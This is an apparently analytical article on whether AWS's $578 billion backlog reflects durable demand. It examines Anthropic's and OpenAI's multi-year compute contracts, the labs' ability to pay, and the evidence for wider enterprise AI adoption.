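A five-year contract earns its return only if the customer pays for all five years, so analysts' and investors' readings of Jassy's statement differ most over who the customers are. If a thousand profitable banks, insurers and retailers had reserved AWS's capacity for 2027, a few would cut back, but probably not all at once, and the case for lasting demand would be strong. If two loss-making AI labs had reserved it instead, whether AWS got paid would depend on whether they could keep raising money. Skeptics think this is roughly the situation.

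Amazon doesn't publish a list of the customers who bought the capacity, but Anthropic's filing for its share offering and the companies' announcements reveal much of it.

### What the backlog can show

AWS's backlog was $244 billion at the end of 2025, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. It reached about $496 billion at the end of June 2026 and $578 billion at the end of September, so it more than doubled in nine months. Amazon doesn't break the backlog down by customer or by year.

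The average remaining life of the contracts, weighted by value, was 6.1 years in the third-quarter filing, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). It had been 6.4 years in June. Most of that drop is due to the three months that had passed, so customers probably signed new contracts about as long as the old ones.

The September backlog is about 3.1 times AWS's run rate, which Amazon put at $184 billion, but AWS will take much longer than three years to deliver it. If AWS delivered the June backlog evenly, it would at first earn at least about $78 billion a year from it, less than half of the $169 billion run rate at the time. The same calculation for September gives about $95 billion a year, about half of that month's run rate.

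These figures are minimums because the contracts differ in length. Suppose half the June backlog had 3.4 years left and the other half had 9.4. The average would still be 6.4 years, but the backlog would bring in $99 billion a year at first, $73 billion from the shorter contracts and $26 billion from the longer ones. That revenue would drop once the shorter contracts ended.

Delivery may well start low and rise, since AWS can't bill for a data center it hasn't built. A ten-year, $100 billion contract could bring in $10 billion every year, or it could start at $2 billion and climb steadily to $18 billion, with less than $4 billion in the second year.

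The backlog therefore doesn't show whether 2027 is largely sold out. AWS is on course for about $175 billion of revenue in 2026, and Jassy's forecast of 40% growth would take it to about $245 billion in 2027. The backlog, if spread evenly over time, would supply $95 billion of that, or about 40%. But Jassy was talking about large blocks of capacity, and Amazon's backlog excludes the many customers who use AWS without a contract longer than a year. AWS could have sold every large block for 2027 and still expect most of that year's revenue to come from other sales.

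### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and get up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The full 5 gigawatts would exceed the 3.9 gigawatts AWS added for all its customers in 2025. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, so most of the capacity was still to come. Amazon said the deal includes tens of millions of Graviton processor cores as well as AI chips.

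Anthropic disclosed the binding terms in its amended filing of 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and pay Amazon the difference if it spends less. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Zitron complained in August that outsiders couldn't see the terms on which AWS's customers could cancel. Outsiders can now see this customer's terms, and they favor Amazon. Sean calls such minimums some of the most bankable revenue the cloud companies have, because most of a typical backlog can shrink if the customer slows down.

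But the minimum is low compared with what analysts expect Anthropic to spend. Spread evenly, it comes to $11 billion a year. Sandler estimated for Barclays, in figures Zitron published, that Anthropic will spend $35.8 billion at AWS in 2028. If Sandler's estimates are right and spending stays at the 2028 level, Anthropic will have spent the full minimum by early 2030, about six years before the contract ends.

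So the contract protects AWS if Anthropic's use collapses, but much less if it merely disappoints. Anthropic could spend less than a third of what Sandler expects in 2028 and still keep pace with an evenly spread minimum. (The real schedule may not be even.)

Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. It invested about $8 billion from 2023, and by April 2026 the stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of that was in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. In the April deal, Amazon invested another $5 billion and may add $20 billion over time. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors had been offering over $800 billion. Amazon apparently got a discount of more than half and secured Anthropic as a customer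 for ten years.

The $13 billion Amazon has paid in equals about 12% of Anthropic's contract minimum, and the full $33 billion would equal 30%, so most of the money for the contract has to come from elsewhere. The Decoder pointed out that the circular arrangement works in the long run only if AI revenue keeps pace with the spending.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025. In February 2026, the two companies announced that they would expand the contract by $100 billion over eight years.

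Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI at the same time, a deal that The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* called near-identical to the Anthropic one. But the proportions are rather different, as Amazon's investment equals 36% of the $138 billion OpenAI has promised to spend. Zitron wrote in August that Amazon had just paid $35 billion of the investment, a part he had understood to depend on OpenAI going public or building artificial general intelligence.

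Spread over eight years, OpenAI's contracts come to about $17 billion a year. Sandler expects OpenAI to spend an average of about $15 billion a year at AWS from 2026 to 2028, so the contracts would cover roughly all the revenue he expects from it, unlike in Anthropic's case. But the companies didn't say in their announcements whether OpenAI could cancel or postpone, so the contracts may be worth less than smaller ones that it couldn't cancel or postpone.

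### The two labs' share of the backlog

Zitron attributes 48% of the June backlog to the two labs. That figure matches the sum of their announced contracts if Anthropic's is counted as $100 billion. Dolphin Research attributed about half of the September backlog to them but didn't explain how it calculated that share.

With Anthropic's $110 billion included, the announced contracts total $248 billion, or 43% of the September figure. Half would be $289 billion, so Dolphin either rounded generously or assumed the labs have signed contracts they haven't announced. The total also slightly overstates what AWS still has to deliver, because it has already delivered some of the capacity.

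The same method gives a rough idea of how much the other customers have added.

| AWS backlog | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announced contracts | $38 billion | $138 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum | not known | $110 billion |
| Everything else | up to $206 billion | about $330 billion |
| Total | $244 billion | $578 billion |

On these figures, the two labs accounted for over 60% of the increase, but the rest of the backlog also grew by about 60% in nine months. Zitron mostly leaves the customers behind that growth out of his argument. Some of them may be smaller AI companies that also depend on investors' money, and OpenAI may have signed more than it has announced.

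The backlog rose by $82 billion in the third quarter, although both labs had announced their big contracts months earlier. Unless one of them signed another without announcing it, most of that increase came from other customers. This is the best support for Jassy's description of the backlog as diversified, which appears in 鲍's translation of the October call. Still, two customers probably account for more than two-fifths of the backlog, which makes "diversified" an odd word for it.

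### Two customers in the revenue

The labs account for a much smaller share of AWS's revenue than of its backlog. Sandler expects them to spend $23.1 billion on AWS's AI services in 2026, about 13% of all AWS revenue. Zitron collected analysts' estimates that the two labs account for 23% of revenue at Microsoft's Azure, for the year to June 2026, and 27% at Google Cloud, so AWS looks less dependent on them than its rivals are. The labs' share of the backlog is larger because they sign unusually long contracts, while many other customers pay as they go. The mix of customers buying large blocks of capacity is probably closer to the mix in the backlog than to the mix in revenue.

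The 13% also may not last. If AWS grows by 40% in both 2027 and 2028, its revenue will rise by about $168 billion, to $343 billion. In Sandler's estimates, AI contributes only about $43 billion of that increase. The rest of AWS would then have to grow by about 37% a year, but AWS as a whole grew by only 20% in 2025.

Sandler made his estimates before Jassy gave the forecast. For Jassy to be right, AI customers will probably have to spend far more than Sandler expected. Some of that spending could be on ordinary servers that agents use, which Amazon doesn't count as AI, but the labs are the most likely source of much of it.

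### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic has promised to pay many suppliers besides Amazon. Its filing lists about $895 billion of future commitments for computing and infrastructure, including the following minimums.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
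| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| All others | $619.2 billion | various | not known |

Anthropic expects to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of computing from Google between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of obligations.

Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second. The annual rate was therefore about $68 billion, compared with the $30 billion that The Next Web reported in April. But its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 77% in the quarter, to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. That left Anthropic with a small operating loss. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, but Fortune reported that most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it says little about Anthropic's ability to pay its bills.)

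Anthropic looks able to cover the next year's payments. Of the $895 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, and Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its revenue stopped growing, it would take in about $68 billion over the year, owe $70 billion for computing, and spend perhaps $31 billion on everything else, assuming those other costs stayed at their third-quarter level. The shortfall would be about $33 billion, a quarter of its cash and short-term investments.

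To avoid spending a larger share of its revenue on computing, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months. Its revenue would have to grow about 24% a quarter, roughly half the third-quarter rate of 47%. This is achievable, although growth has already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter.

Payments in later years will be harder to meet. About $826 billion falls due after September 2027, an average of $92 billion a year over the nine years to 2036. The early years will be above that average because many of the contracts end sooner. If Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it needs revenue of about $158 billion a year to pay $92 billion. That is 2.3 times its third-quarter rate, which it would reach in a little over two years at 10% growth a quarter. If its revenue stopped growing at $100 billion, it would have to spend nearly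 all of it on computing.

Anthropic's customers haven't committed for as long as Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, and that Anthropic's margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed. AWS has in effect passed some of its risk to Anthropic, which can't pass it on to its customers. If enough of them leave, AWS bears that risk again.

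A minimum that Anthropic can't cancel only partly protects Amazon. If Anthropic ran out of money, Amazon would have a legal claim alongside many other suppliers, and Amazon's contract is only about 12% of what Anthropic has promised to pay. On these figures, Anthropic looks able to pay for the AWS capacity it has booked for 2027. Its payments for 2028 and after depend on growth that will probably continue for a while but isn't guaranteed.

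### OpenAI's means

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. Zitron reported in August that OpenAI projected spending $750 billion on computing over the next three and a half years, or about $214 billion a year. He concluded that the company would soon need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue or have to raise at least half a trillion dollars.

OpenAI's projected spending isn't binding, and the company could scale back its plans if it can't raise the money. The effect on AWS depends on whose contracts OpenAI would cut. Sandler expects it to spend $15 billion at AWS in 2027, only about 7% of the average annual figure in the projection, so OpenAI could abandon most of its expansion and still pay AWS in full. Or it could decide that AWS is one of the easier suppliers to put off, particularly as Amazon is a large shareholder and wouldn't want to push it into bankruptcy.

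Amazon's investment in OpenAI could cover OpenAI's AWS bill for a few years, but that mostly shows that Amazon can fund its own customer. OpenAI's AWS contracts run into the 2030s. They are weaker evidence of durable demand than Anthropic's contracts because the terms are less clear and Amazon's money covers more of the early bill.

### Demand from other companies

Bedrock gives the clearest sign of demand beyond the labs. In its second-quarter release, Amazon said Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers and had added more of them in six months than in its first two years. Customers also spent more on Bedrock in that quarter than in all previous quarters combined. That growth is remarkable even from a small base, and it can't come from just two labs.

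Many of these customers use the labs' models through Bedrock. In April, Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers running Claude on Bedrock. Dolphin found in Anthropic's filing that about half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies. So part of what Anthropic pays AWS is money that banks and software companies have already paid for Claude.

Those companies may also change models without leaving AWS. According to Millward, Jassy said on the October call that six to eight models could handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers would use several. If Jassy is right, a bank that dropped Claude for another model on Bedrock would still be an AWS customer, but it would no longer be helping Anthropic pay for its 5 gigawatts.

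The AI use reported in surveys is less impressive than Bedrock's growth. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

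These surveys leave a lot of room for growth, which is consistent with Jassy's forecast about the middle of his barbell, but they are a poor measure of demand for computing. The Census Bureau's share counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus and a bank that runs thousands of agents as one business each. A few hundred big companies could therefore fill a data center without changing the overall share much.

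The evidence on profits is more worrying. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. The flat share doesn't rule out larger gains at companies that already had some. But large companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on Bedrock, and if AI isn't starting to raise profits at more of them, some will presumably cut back. They can do that in a month, whereas Anthropic's contract with AWS lasts until 2036.

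Demand from other customers is growing fast but is still too small to replace the labs' spending. On Sandler's figures for 2026, other customers would have to spend 3.7 times as much on AWS's AI services to make up for losing the labs.

### If a lab gives up its capacity

People who are less worried about the labs can answer that AWS doesn't need any particular customer to stay, because while supply is short it could rent somebody else whatever capacity a lab gives up. Dolphin is similarly relaxed. It considers the backlog rather concentrated but points out that the demand is at least under contract.

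Good evidence for this is that in late 2026 customers were paying more than before even for old Trainium chips. Amazon had also just made Trainium easier for newcomers to use. According to 鲍's translation, Jassy said developers could now run existing programs on Trainium without rewriting them if they were written in PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models.

The answer works best if one lab loses users to another. If Claude fell behind and its users moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would need fewer servers and OpenAI would need more. OpenAI might want to take over a finished data center that already has power and chips. AWS could lose some money in the changeover but still keep the machines in use.

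Renting the capacity to other customers works much less well if investors lose confidence in all the labs at once, because AWS would be trying to fill several gigawatts just as its largest potential tenants were cutting back. The labs' own demand also helps make capacity scarce. Fortune reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which means it was helping to bid up the price of spare machines. If Anthropic stopped paying, AWS would have to replace it in a market that had just lost one of its most eager bidders.

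AWS would survive if the labs couldn't pay, but its losses would be large. If Anthropic spent only $11 billion at AWS in 2028, instead of the $35.8 billion that Sandler expects, and AWS couldn't find another tenant, AWS would grow by about 30% that year instead of 40%. If both labs paid nothing in 2028, it would still grow by about 17%. The loss of profit would be more serious, because AWS would already have paid for the servers. The $56 billion of revenue lost if neither lab paid equals more than three-quarters of AWS's operating profit at its current annual rate. If the labs are spending more than Sandler expects, as Jassy's growth forecast seems to require, these losses would be bigger.

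The answer also fails if supply catches up, even if every lab stays in business. AWS could still find new customers, but at lower prices, and whether it made money would depend on how much of the servers' cost it had yet to recover. If supply recovers at the end of 2028, as Jassy suggested to Horowitz it might, Anthropic's contract will still have more than seven years left.
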